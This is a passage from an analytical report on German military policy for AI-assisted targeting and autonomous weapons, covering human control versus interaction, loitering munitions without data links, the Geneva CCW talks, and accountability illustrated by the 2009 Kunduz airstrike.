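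The requirement makes sense even before anyone has run that trial. Practice without AI takes training time, but a staff that has rehearsed the paper procedure at least knows the basics of working without the software. It also gives commanders a baseline for judging whether the software still improves their staff's decisions or the staff has only come to depend on it.

### Answering first, and asking a second person

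With delayed display, the officer records his own judgement before he sees the machine's. Similarly, the BMVg wants people doing staff and administrative work to use language models mainly to check quality and to reflect, and it requires that the steps of their own judgement always stay visible. It would be reasonable to ask at least as much of a targeting staff.

In both aircraft experiments, everyone answered before seeing the advice. No group saw the advice first, so the experiments are poor tests of this order, but they show that delaying the advice is practical for quick decisions and produces a useful record. When there are two possible answers, random advice contradicts a person half the time. Assuming nobody changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, the summary statistics imply that the cadets switched to the advised answer in about 28 percent of disagreements and the public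 in about 46 percent. An army could collect the same figures for its own officers and compare them with how often the software was right.

When the display of the software's advice is delayed until an officer has committed to an answer, he may defend that answer against good advice. The delay also does nothing about targets that the software left out.

An independent second review would add another person. The four-eyes principle in K-9000/102 requires specialists who were not directly involved in developing the system to validate it. It does not require a second officer to review an individual proposed target.

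The benefit of a second officer depends on how independent he is of the first. Suppose the software proposes 40 false targets and the first officer catches half, leaving 20. An equally good colleague who starts from the original images without knowing the first officer's verdicts would catch half of the rest, leaving 10. If he sees the first officer's approval before he starts, or if the same misleading picture fools both of them, he may catch hardly any. Two reviewers also take twice the working time. If each wrongly rejects one real target in ten, and both must approve a target, the pair will reject almost two in ten.

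Romeo and Conti's support for independent verification favours both methods, but the Munich, nine-country and West Point experiments did not compare staffs that used them with staffs that did not. The Bundeswehr could make that comparison in an ordinary exercise by planting false targets and randomly assigning officers to see the software's answer either before or after giving their own. Half of each group would also have a second reviewer. The exercise would have to count the real targets that officers rejected as well as the false ones they approved, because otherwise a safeguard that made officers reject every target would get a perfect score.

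## Human control and human interaction

A second reviewer or a delayed display can only help if an officer looks at the target before the attack. The German defence ministry (BMVg) does not require this for every attack. It states in K-9000/102 that human control is not the same as human interaction, and that not every use of a weapon needs interaction.

Human interaction is a person's direct act during a particular use of force, such as approving a target or aborting an attack. Human control means the arrangements by which people determine, foresee and answer for what a system does, including limits they set in advance. A gunner who presses a button because of an on-screen prompt has interacted with the weapon but may have had little control over it. An officer who restricts a weapon to one kind of target, in one area, for ten minutes, may control it well without interacting with it again.

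The ministry expects people to take part in selecting and engaging targets "whenever possible", to a degree that depends on the operational context. Less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians and their infrastructure, than in a city. The concept does not make clear what counts as "possible". Almost any attack could wait for a person's approval if the army accepted the delay and kept a radio link open. But if the ministry means possible without losing the fight, an officer can skip approval whenever speed matters.

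### Nine conditions for control

Germany's commitment comes from the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems, of February 2025. The ministry cites it for the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and describes the commitment as political, which means it is not a treaty obligation. It also admits that states have no common understanding of how to put human control into practice. Germany and France want all parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to adopt a set of parameters. In their view, people have control over weapons with autonomous AI functions if, among other things, they meet nine conditions:

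| People must | When |
|---|---|
| have suitable training | before use |
| understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings affect it | before use |
| be able to evaluate and monitor its reliability | before and during use |
| set and validate the rules for its use | before use |
| set a precise frame for its missions, including aim, target types, duration and area | before each mission |
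| ensure by testing and certification that it is reliable, safe and predictable, and guard it against unwanted access | before use |
| carry out the legal weapons review | before use |
| take responsibility for the decision to use it, for its settings and for any violations of the law | before and after use |
| use it only within a responsible human chain of command | throughout |

The ministry lists only the conditions, so the timing in the right-hand column is an interpretation. On this reading, people exercise most of their control before launch. The mission frame matters most in battle, because a commander sets it for the specific situation, while the tests and training may be months old. He might limit a munition to self-propelled guns, inside one wood, between 14:00 and 14:20. He can take responsibility for that decision if he has good reason to believe that the software will not mistake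 a forestry machine for a gun.

This means the commander has to make the judgement that Innere Führung requires earlier. He has to weigh facts, law and values for a whole wood over twenty minutes, whereas an officer who approves a single strike can look at what is there at the time. The commander's task is harder in that respect, although he may have more time and quiet for it.

None of the nine conditions requires that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch. The closest is the requirement to monitor its reliability, but an army could meet that by studying earlier strikes. The words "among other things" allow for a tenth condition, and the dispute over loitering munitions is largely about whether the law already contains one.

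### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

The ministry's narrow definition of a lethal autonomous weapon covers only weapons that are meant primarily to kill people and operate without any human influence or control. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) uses a much broader definition that includes any weapon system able to select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions, even if a person switched it on.

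If a soldier launches a munition into a wood, where it picks out and attacks a tank, the munition is an autonomous weapon under the broad definition but not under the German one. Even a munition that picked out and attacked individual soldiers would fall outside the German definition if somebody had set its search area.

The German government bases its policy on a similar distinction. In its April 2026 answer to a parliamentary question, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), it separates weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects fully autonomous weapons and works for an international ban on them. It wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions.

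Germany gives up very little by rejecting fully autonomous weapons on these terms, because few armies would want a weapon that nobody could influence at all. A defender of the policy can fairly say that this hardly matters, since real weapons belong in the middle category and the government wants rules for those. The policy's effect then depends almost entirely on those rules.

The broad definition can cover a ship's automatic missile defence, which few people want to ban. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots therefore asks for a ban only on autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, with restrictions on the rest. The Left party proposed a similar binding ban in the Bundestag on weapons that select and attack people by themselves. Parliament rejected the motion on 12 November 2026, according to the Berliner Zeitung.

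### "In the loop", "meaningful" and "appropriate"

"A human in the loop" usually means that a weapon cannot attack until a person has acted. This is the easiest of the common phrases to check, because a log shows whether someone pressed the button. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, considers the idea too crude. In the Industriemagazin interview *Politologe Sauer*, he prefers "meaningful human control", which he thinks most German generals have come to accept. For Sauer, this means that a person must know the situation well enough to foresee what the weapon will do and, if necessary, influence it, and must then bear responsibility for its use. Engineers provide part of this control through the weapon's design, and soldiers provide the rest when they use it.

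Sauer's version is demanding but hard to measure. Stop Killer Robots uses the same idea to argue for bans, while Sauer uses it to defend weapons that sometimes act alone, so shared wording may hide disagreement about which weapons are acceptable. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, the legal scholar Marxsen (2026) writes that human control still needs to be defined more precisely, and he wants Germany to press hard for international regulation.

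The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise such judgement, but it does not fix a level or require a person to approve each attack. Arguments have continued within the United States. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported in May that the AI company Anthropic had refused to release its AI for autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had then classified the company as a supply-chain risk.

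The Franco-German wording contains both "judgement" and "control", and "context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate". The nine conditions make the Franco-German wording more useful, because an inspector can at least ask whether a commander set a duration and an area.

### A frigate and nine missiles

Sauer gives the example of a frigate on the high seas that has to fend off nine fast anti-ship missiles. He thinks nobody can or should intervene by hand at that point, and that the machine should save the ship.

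Rough figures support him. Suppose the radar detects the nine missiles 30 kilometres away and they fly at 300 metres per second. The crew has 100 seconds until impact, or about 11 seconds for each missile if an officer approves every shot separately. At 900 metres per second, the officer would have less than 4 seconds for each. The interceptors also need time to fly, so there is even less time to decide. The officer could release fire on all nine with one command, but that differs little from switching the system to automatic a minute earlier.

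If a human had to approve every shot, this frigate would probably be sunk. By the other standards, the crew can have control without interaction. The officers know that they are on the open sea, they restrict the system to fast objects flying low towards the ship, and they switch it on only while the threat lasts. Airliners do not fly five metres above the waves, so these limits fairly reliably prevent the worst mistake, which would be shooting one down.

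The answer depends on those facts and not on the type of weapon. If the captain leaves the system on automatic for three weeks, or sails into a strait below a busy air route, he is less able to predict what it will shoot at. The Patriot accidents of 2003 happened partly because it was established practice to leave the missiles on automatic. Having a person decide to fire does not rule out such accidents either, since people on the Vincennes decided to fire on an airliner.

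The German government could justify automatic defence in these terms, but its April answer avoided the issue. Members of parliament had asked whether defences might suffer in foreseeable cases where significant human control is no longer possible, such as large drone swarms. The government replied that there was no such danger and that the Bundeswehr always used AI within the law and its rules of engagement. It did not explain whether people would control such a defence by setting limits in advance or would have to approve the shots.

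### A loitering munition without a link

The distinction between control and interaction is harder to apply in a town. Suppose a soldier sends a loitering munition towards a rocket launcher parked near the first houses. Enemy jamming cuts the data link, so he can no longer see the munition's camera feed or call off the attack.

Manufacturers build autonomy into such munitions partly for this situation. Sauer told Industriemagazin that Russia had changed the software of its Lancet munitions to make them resistant to Ukrainian jamming. He said that past a certain point no radio link holds and the munition flies the last hundred metres by itself. Sauer considers it impractical to say that armies must never use such weapons. Without the munition, the army would fire artillery at the same launcher, and nobody can steer an ordinary shell after firing. He therefore compares the munition with the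 force an army would otherwise use, which may be more dangerous to civilians.

The comparison with a shell is a good one, but its strength depends on how long the munition flies alone. At 50 metres per second, a munition that flies alone for only the last hundred metres does so for two seconds. A shell fired from 20 kilometres away is in the air for roughly a minute, so the munition is better on this measure. If jamming cuts the link five kilometres out, the munition flies alone for 100 seconds, which is somewhat worse than the shell. If it may keep searching for twenty minutes, a bus can arrive, unload and leave before it strikes.

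A gunner chooses where a shell should land, and a soldier who confirmed a particular launcher on his screen before the link failed has made a similar choice. But if the munition loses that launcher behind a building and searches for another, the soldier has chosen only a category of target, and the software determines which object in the town belongs to it.

A member of the Bundestag asked its research service, whose staff do not speak for parliament, under what conditions human involvement in a decision amounts to effective and legally sufficient control. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), which the service completed on 6 November, accepts that lethal autonomous weapons do not in themselves violate international law. It sets out five criteria: understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring with the possibility of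 stepping in, effective means of intervention, and the attribution of responsibility. The ministry's nine conditions cover understanding, predictability and responsibility, but not the two criteria about intervening.

The Süddeutsche Zeitung made the study public. Ismar's *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei „Kamikazedrohnen“* quotes the study's finding that weapons without a continuous data link pose a "special challenge" for human control. According to Presse Augsburg's *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen*, the research service does not consider launching the weapon and defining its target sufficient control. If humans cannot intervene, it considers lawful use possible only in very limited circumstances, such as in remote deserts or on the high seas.

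Natali Gbele, who researches international law at the University of Munich, argues in HeadTopics' *Kamikazedrohnen* that the law requires soldiers to exercise discretion in every situation during an attack. She argues that choosing the target is not enough because much can change before the drone reaches it.

This requirement would be too strict if it applied to every weapon. Artillery crews also lose all influence over a shell once they fire it, and nobody thinks the law confines artillery to unpopulated areas. The requirement makes more sense if it becomes stricter as the software decides more after launch. A munition that finishes an attack on a vehicle a soldier has confirmed is close to a shell, while one that searches a town for a new target needs somebody who can stop it. The legal duty to take all feasible precautions may also affect the choice of munition. A commander who has one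 with a working link and one without should probably choose the one he can call back.

The study and the ministry disagree less than the headlines suggested. The ministry accepts less interaction at sea and in the air because civilians are far away, and the research service gives deserts and the high seas as examples of such places. Both treat the surroundings as decisive. They seem to differ over land where civilians live, including the area for which the Bundeswehr is buying these munitions. The German brigade in Lithuania is to receive them first, from 2027.

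Two journalists read the study in opposite ways on the day it became public. Monroy (2026), in *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law*, reports that the brigade was testing about 100 loitering munitions that week, and that the study casts doubt on whether it can use them lawfully. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, objects that the 23-page study deals with lethal autonomous weapons in general and cannot be a specific opinion on these munitions, which look comparatively unproblematic by its standards. Wiegold is right about the study's subject, but a conclusion about weapons without a data link applies to any munition while it flies without one. Presse Augsburg reports that some of the German munitions are supposed to attack without a link. Whether the Bundeswehr would break the law depends on its rules for that part of the flight, which it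 has not published.

Nicole Gohlke, a member of parliament for the Left, does not want to wait for the rules and accused the government of knowingly accepting violations of international law by ordering such munitions in large numbers. Her accusation goes further than the study as the newspapers describe it, because an army can own munitions that can attack without a link and still forbid its soldiers to use them that way in a town.

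The government had already answered a parliamentary question on armed unmanned systems in November. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026) summarises the government's view that these systems are subject to the same international and constitutional rules as other weapons. According to the Berliner Zeitung, the government also confirmed that an attack must stop immediately if an enemy soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. It is not obvious how a soldier could stop an attack after losing the link to the weapon. If the duty binds only someone who can still see the target and stop the weapon, it is weakest for the munitions that armies value because they work without a link.

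A lost-link rule would help. Before launch, the commander would decide what the munition does if the connection fails: crash in an empty field, finish an attack that a person has already approved, or keep searching. For a town, the Bundeswehr could forbid further searching and allow a munition to finish an approved attack only within a few seconds of losing the link. Engineers could build that limit into the software, and an inspector could test it with a jammer. The army would then lose many munitions in a town full of jammers, and some enemy launchers would survive to fire again.

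### An officer with a long target list

An officer who approves 40 machine-generated targets on a screen in ten minutes has 15 seconds for each. He can do little more in that time than look for obvious blunders, even though he is in the loop, interacts with the system often, and is logged as having made 40 human decisions. He can foresee little about the strikes and could not explain most of them the next day.

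Sauer, quoted by HeadTopics, sees the Israeli system Lavender as a failure of this kind because people were in the decision loop but had only a few seconds to approve dozens of targets. The Israeli army rejects the criticism and replies that a human always makes the final decision, but this does not answer Sauer, who does not deny that a human decided. Kahn and colleagues doubted the reports that approvals took only seconds, so the case may not have happened as Sauer describes it.

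The American phrase at least points to the right question, which is whether the officer exercised any judgement. The nine German conditions are of limited help because the ministry wrote them for weapon systems with autonomous functions, and a program that only produces a list is not such a system. The concept's general principle that people keep control over critical decisions does apply to such programs, as do its rules on training and plausibility checks. An officer's training and understanding of the software would matter here too. But even if the ministry extended all nine conditions to target lists, none of them limits how many targets one person may approve in an hour. The ministry could add such a limit for each type of target and terrain, based on what trained officers manage in exercises.

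### Where must a human decide?

The ministry's critics in the autumn of 2026 concentrated on the sentences about interaction. Presse Augsburg summarises their comments to the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung. Jutta Weber, a technology researcher at Paderborn University, said the concept leaves completely open where a human must decide in the kill chain, the sequence of identifying, selecting and attacking a target. Sauer called the same paper almost a textbook treatment because it does justice to the complexity of the matter.

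Both descriptions are accurate, because a textbook and a rule serve different purposes. The right amount of interaction depends on the sea, the town, the speed of the threat and the type of target, as the frigate and the munition show. But a lieutenant with a jammed munition needs to know what he may do, and "it depends on the operational context" leaves him to work that out. The ministry could keep the principle and also specify, for each weapon and type of terrain, who makes the last decision and how long the weapon may act after it. K-9000/102 is a framework, and more detailed regulations are to follow, so Weber's objection may be premature. It would become much more serious if the brigade received the munitions before those regulations.

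Ralf Stegner, a Social Democrat who chairs the Bundestag's subcommittee on arms control, wants clearer rules. He said the concept showed effort but was not yet the gold standard, and that Germany had to set a good example. His criticism was more than routine opposition, because the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, belongs to the same party.

On Weber's question, a ministry spokesman told the Berliner Zeitung that the decision to use military force must remain with people "without gaps" within a responsible chain of command. The newspaper pointed out that he did not name any weapon with autonomous functions that the Bundeswehr uses or is buying, or say whether a person must approve every attack or whether one permission beforehand is enough. If one permission is enough, "without gaps" would allow twenty minutes of unsupervised searching as long as an officer authorised it, which is probably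 less strict than most people would take the phrase to mean.

### Two more years in Geneva

States could settle some of this by treaty, and they have discussed it under the CCW for more than a decade. The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday, 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. They failed because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, a report by the Associated Press. Activists blamed Russia above all, and also the United States.

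The conference agreed only that a group of government experts should work for two more years, and did not commit to binding rules. However, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the experts may develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

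There are reasons to be sceptical of the new mandate. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the 2021 review conference also ended by sending the subject back to experts, and the consensus rule will still apply in 2028. This time the experts have more to build on, since they had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, though not on whether it should be binding.

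Germany was cautious. Before the conference, its defence ministry told the Berliner Zeitung that it sought a follow-up mandate for the experts, and it got one. Some disappointed states are considering a treaty outside the CCW, modelled on the Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel mines. Willing states negotiated that convention among themselves in the 1990s, and more than 160 have ratified it. Presse Augsburg reports that the German Foreign Office opposes the idea because the states that lead in the technology would probably stay away and the treaty would achieve little. Stegner thinks it deserves consideration if states want a quick result, and that it could put pressure on those that blocked negotiations in Geneva. Austria's chief negotiator, George-Wilhelm Gallhofer, wants to examine the next steps with like-minded states, but none of them has yet launched a formal initiative.

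## Accountability for decisions shaped by software

An army that obeyed a strict treaty on autonomous weapons could still bomb the wrong building, and somebody would have to answer for the deaths. The German defence ministry's (BMVg) nine conditions make people responsible for the use of such weapons, but "responsibility" has at least four meanings here, and a person or a state may be responsible in one sense but not another.

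### Who answers for the warehouse?

Suppose the division bombs the warehouse that its software flagged as a rocket depot. The building held only furniture, and two people die.

| Kind of responsibility | Who may bear it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | The officer who approved the strike, his commander, the buyer and the developer | What each of them knew or should have found out, and what each could have changed |
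| Criminal liability | Individuals, most likely whoever ordered or approved the strike | Whether a person's conduct and state of mind match a defined offence |
| State responsibility | Germany | Whether the strike broke international law |
| Duty to explain | The officer, his superiors and the ministry | Whether they can give the facts and their reasons |

Software cannot bear any of the four kinds of responsibility. A careless officer can deserve blame without having committed a crime, since an honest mistake about a building is usually not a war crime. Germany is responsible to other states for what its soldiers do in war, whichever soldier made the mistake. The duty to explain is the widest of the four because it applies even if the strike was lawful.

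### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly answer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if he knows the relevant facts and has enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns during use can change the rules by which it acts.
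3. Its maker and its operator then cannot predict or control everything it does.
4. So neither of them is responsible for harm that they could not predict or control.

Society must therefore either give up such machines or accept the gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
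2. The programmers cannot answer for a robot's choice of target if they built it to choose for itself and warned the army that it might choose wrongly.
3. The commanding officer cannot fairly answer for that choice, because his orders do not determine it.
4. The robot cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
5. So armies may not use such robots.

Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets. In the warehouse case an officer approved the target, so Sparrow's step about the commanding officer fails. But if the officer had fifteen seconds and saw only a label, he lacked the knowledge that Matthias's first premise requires.

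Matthias moves too quickly from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody is responsible for it". People can be responsible for an error they could not predict if they knew the risk and acted anyway. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend cannot predict whether a car is coming, but he is still to blame if he hits one. In the invented town, only about 40 percent of the software's flags were correct. No officer could tell in advance which ones, but an officer who knew that figure and approved every flag would be responsible for accepting so many wrongful attacks.

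Even proper tests leave some errors that nobody had reason to expect. Shells and maps produce such errors too, and people call them accidents. A defender of Sparrow could answer that one hidden software fault may cause hundreds of accidents in a week, across every unit that uses the software. This is a strong reason to restrict software whose faults nobody can find in time, but it does not show that responsibility disappears whenever a machine learns.

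### Commanders, buyers and designers

Command responsibility is one way to fill the gap. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. He cannot predict what every soldier will do, but he has to supervise them. By analogy, he would answer for using untested software in a town or for ignoring reports that its flags were wrong.

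The analogy works better in ethics than in law. Command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, and software cannot commit one. The officer who approved the warehouse as a target has probably not committed one either, if he honestly believed it was a depot. The commander then has no crime to answer for under this rule, although he can still be liable for orders he gave himself.

Another reply is to divide responsibility among the people who shaped the strike. The developer chose the minimum score for a flag. The buyer accepted tests on armoured columns in open country. The commander used the software in a town and allowed his officer one minute per flag. An investigator can judge each decision separately, which is more promising than searching for a single culprit.

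The BMVg requires the systems it buys to be validated against NATO's principles for responsible AI, to prevent a "break in responsibility" when outside firms make design decisions. Validation gives the buyer a reason to trust a system, but someone must still answer for the minimum score the system has to reach, and suppliers' terms of use may limit what the suppliers answer for.

When responsibility is shared, each of the four people can blame the other three. Large organisations had this problem long before AI. It is easier to manage if each person answers fully for his own decision, so that the buyer answers for accepting irrelevant tests rather than for a quarter of the blame for two deaths. Even so, a criminal court cannot combine four careless acts into one war crime, so the consequences will mostly be moral, disciplinary and political.

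### What Colonel Klein knew at Kunduz

Germany's best-documented mistaken strike, which involved no AI, came after insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers in northern Afghanistan on 3 September 2009 and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a base commanded by the German colonel Georg Klein. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the insurgents enlisted villagers to siphon off fuel so that the tankers would move again.

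Shortly after midnight, Klein's command post saw the tankers, several vehicles and many people on video from an aircraft. The video could not show who the people were, because the Taliban dressed like everyone else. An informant, who had given reliable information a few days earlier, said that they were all insurgents. Klein had a captain check this with him in at least seven calls. Klein also knew that it was the middle of the night, that the nearest village was at least 850 metres away and that insurgents dominated the area. He had been warned that they planned to attack his base with vehicles full of explosives.

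When the aircraft ran low on fuel, headquarters would replace it only if troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein declared that they were, although there had been no contact in the literal sense. The pilots of two American F-15s suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people. Klein refused and ordered an attack, choosing 500-pound bombs over the heavier ones the pilots recommended. The bombs fell at 1.49 a.m. and killed, among others, two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged 12 and 8.

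Nobody has established how many people died in the strike. Prosecutors thought it had probably killed or injured about 50 people, while the UN mission in Afghanistan counted 74 dead civilians. According to a Bundestag paper, the number of civilian dead is impossible to determine.

### How the proceedings ended

Germany's federal prosecutor general opened a criminal investigation of Klein and a sergeant on 12 March 2010 and closed it on 16 April. The war crime of launching an attack that causes disproportionate civilian harm requires direct intent, which meant Klein would have had to expect such harm with certainty. The prosecutor believed Klein's statement that he expected no civilian harm. He also ruled out murder because he considered the strike lawful given what Klein knew. He added that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the military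 advantage.

Hanan tried to force a prosecution, but a court in Düsseldorf rejected his motion in 2011 and the Federal Constitutional Court rejected his complaint in 2015. He and another relative also sued Germany for compensation and lost in three courts. The last of these, the Federal Court of Justice, held on 6 October 2016 that individuals cannot claim compensation directly under international law. It also held that German state liability law does not cover foreigners whom the Bundeswehr harms in an armed conflict abroad, and that in any case Klein had not culpably broken the law. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take the compensation case in 2020, but raised constitutional objections to the blanket exclusion without settling the question.

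Hanan also lost at the European Court of Human Rights, which found unanimously on 16 February 2021 that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to the press release in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). The judges ruled on Germany's investigation, not on the legality of the strike (Verfassungsblog, 2021). They held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths even though they happened in Afghanistan. The ruling therefore provides a legal basis for the duty to explain future strikes abroad.

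The German parliament's commission of inquiry reached a harsher verdict in 2011. It found that Klein had partly violated the mission's rules of engagement, that the strike could not count as proportionate given the information available to the commission, and that he should not have ordered it. But it also found his decision understandable, because he had acted to the best of his knowledge and to protect his soldiers.

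The strike led to no conviction, and no court awarded compensation. Germany voluntarily paid 5,000 dollars each to the families of 91 people who died and to eleven people who were injured. *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case*, by ECCHR, a human rights organisation in contact with Hanan, reports that the families still wanted an official apology and that Klein's promotion to brigadier general had further disappointed them.

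Much of what people fear from AI had therefore already happened in 2009, when many people died and no individual was criminally liable. The law requires a guilty mind, which an honestly mistaken officer does not have. Moral responsibility is harder to settle. Klein's refusal of the low pass is probably the most troubling part of his conduct, since the pass might have scattered the villagers and he needed no further intelligence to order it. The prosecutor answered that a warning could also have let the fighters escape.

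### Which records made the reconstruction possible

Investigators could trace the night almost minute by minute because several people and machines had recorded it independently. The Generalbundesanwalt's closing decision, *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (2010), lists the main sources, including video recordings, a military police report with 44 annexes, Klein's written statement of 5 September, and 164 folders from the defence ministry. The prosecutor also used minutes of the radio traffic with the pilots and questioned Klein, the sergeant and two witnesses.

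The record is weakest where it concerns people. The captain was the only other person present when the informant's reports came in, so the prosecutor had to rely heavily on his account of them. A German team reached the sandbank almost eleven hours after the strike and found an extensively altered site with no bodies. Klein took part in some of the interviews that followed. The radio minutes showed that he refused the low pass, but the prosecutor had to infer what he believed from his conduct and from what he and others said later.

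### If software had assessed the people at the river

Software might have prevented the order, as Grübel and Müller suggest, if it had detected people walking over from the villages or figures the size of children. But it could not have identified the Taliban by their clothes any better than the pilots could. It might also have learned from earlier strikes that men around a hijacked tanker at night are insurgents, in which case its output would have matched the informant's account.

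Suppose the software had marked 70 people at the tankers and labelled each of them "fighter, 95 percent". If the scores are accurate and the errors independent, the expected number of civilians is 70 × 0.05 = 3.5, and the chance that there are none is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3 percent. The labels therefore support an attack less strongly than they appear to, because Klein had asked whether any civilians were present, and each label gives only the probability that one person is a fighter. In practice the errors would not be independent, because whatever caused the software to mislabel one villager would probably cause it to mislabel his neighbours.

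The software could also have changed Klein's legal position. A false "no civilians" from a well-tested system would have strengthened his defence, since he could have cited it as another reason for his belief. A warning would have weakened his defence, because if the log recorded that his screen had displayed "civilians likely" at 1.30, he could hardly have claimed that he had no reason to suspect their presence. He might still have escaped conviction for the war crime, which requires near certainty, but it would have been much harder to argue that he took all feasible precautions.

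An officer is legally safer with software that gives reassuring output than with software that shows how uncertain its output is, so armies have an incentive to choose the reassuring kind. An army that wants accurate warnings must hold the people who chose a reassuring display accountable, as well as the officer who used it.

A prosecutor would also need different evidence. In 2010 he could ask whether the informant had been right before. To assess the software, he would need its test results for crowds at night, the version in use, the minimum score and the exact picture on Klein's screen.

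### The record the ministry requires

In K-9000/102, the BMVg requires automatic logs of a system's inputs, outputs and any changes made to it, kept in storage that nobody can alter. Every version of the model, data and settings must have its own reference so that engineers can restore an earlier one. In safety-critical uses, the system must record every decision path without gaps. Each system also needs a file on its purpose, performance, limits, risks and biases.

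These rules could make software easier to investigate than an informant. If engineers restore the version that flagged the warehouse and feed it the same pictures, it should flag the warehouse again, provided the model has no random steps. They can then remove the lorries from the pictures and see whether the flag disappears. Nobody could repeat Klein's night in the command post without the seventh call to see what would have changed.

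A recorded decision path can show which model detected a lorry and which put a warehouse on the target list. But each model performs millions of numerical operations, and even a complete record of them would not give an officer or a judge a reason for its output that they could assess.

The concept's section on ethics requires tamper-proof storage of all activity where this is "called for", while its later section on audits requires it for all activity, without that condition. Regular reviews are to cover the "archiving or deletion" of records, but the logging rules set no minimum period for keeping them. The Kunduz litigation lasted more than eleven years, so an army that deleted its logs after five would have destroyed them while the case was still running. A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it strikes, so if jamming has cut the link, there may be no record of its last minutes.

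### "A responsible person or system component"

One of the concept's process rules covers assigning responsibility by role. It requires a responsible "person or system component" to be clearly named for every decision. On its face, this would allow the record for the warehouse to name the target-ranking module and no human being.

On a milder reading, the rule may only ask engineers to identify the component that produced an output, since the same chapter calls software outputs "AI decisions". A component would then be responsible for an incorrect flag in the way a worn valve is responsible for a leak. Identifying it is useful for repairs, and the BMVg may have meant nothing more, since its concept also covers office software.

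The rule's heading is about assigning responsibility, but the word "or" makes naming a person optional. This contradicts the concept's principle that AI supports decisions and people make them. It also contradicts Innere Führung, because a soldier cannot transfer accountability for a decision to a module. Investigators who found "target ranking, version 4.2" in the field for the responsible party would know where to look for the fault, but they would not know which person to question.

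The ministry could fix the rule by replacing "or" with "and". The record would then name both the component that produced the flag and the person who is accountable for acting on it. For outputs that no officer reviews, such as the thousands of objects the software discards, it could name whoever approved the minimum score. More detailed regulations are still to come, so there is time to make this change before investigators have to rely on such a record.

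### What logs cannot show

Suppose the log of a strike on a warehouse shows that the officer opened the drone video at 02:14, closed it after four minutes and approved the strike at 02:19. The log would be the same whether he studied the video and weighed the deaths of two civilians or just waited long enough to make it look as if he had.

A log can provide much stronger evidence that an officer failed to exercise judgement than that he exercised it. If the officer never opened the video, he did not weigh what was on it. If he approved 40 targets in ten minutes, he did not review them carefully, whatever he says later. To establish anything more, investigators depend on testimony and inference from conduct, as the prosecutor did in Klein's case. They would also have to ask about events outside the system, such as a phone call at 02:16 from a superior demanding a quick decision.

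The army could ask the officer to write one sentence before each strike on why the target was lawful and the expected harm acceptable. This would at least put his reasons on record before he knew the outcome. After a few weeks, though, many officers would probably paste in the same sentence, and a language model could write a new one for every target. Spot checks that made him explain a target from memory would be harder to fake.

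Logs can also change the behaviour they record. Officers who know that investigators check how long they kept the video open will leave it open for longer. This does no harm if some of them watch it, but it makes the recorded time worthless as evidence of care.

Finally, a record helps only people who are allowed to read it. The BMVg limits access to people who need to know, with good reason, since an enemy could learn from a target list how to hide. Most of the facts in the Kunduz case were classified. Hanan's lawyer saw only the unclassified parts of the file, and the Düsseldorf court then dismissed the motion partly because it did not discuss the evidence, including the radio minutes and the video, thoroughly enough. The judges were not sure which evidence the lawyer had been able to see. Even with perfect logs, a family in Hanan's position could face the same difficulty under the same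 secrecy rules. An independent investigator with a security clearance could read the logs for the family and tell them at least what the software had reported, who had approved the strike and how long that person had taken.

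## Turning values into technical requirements

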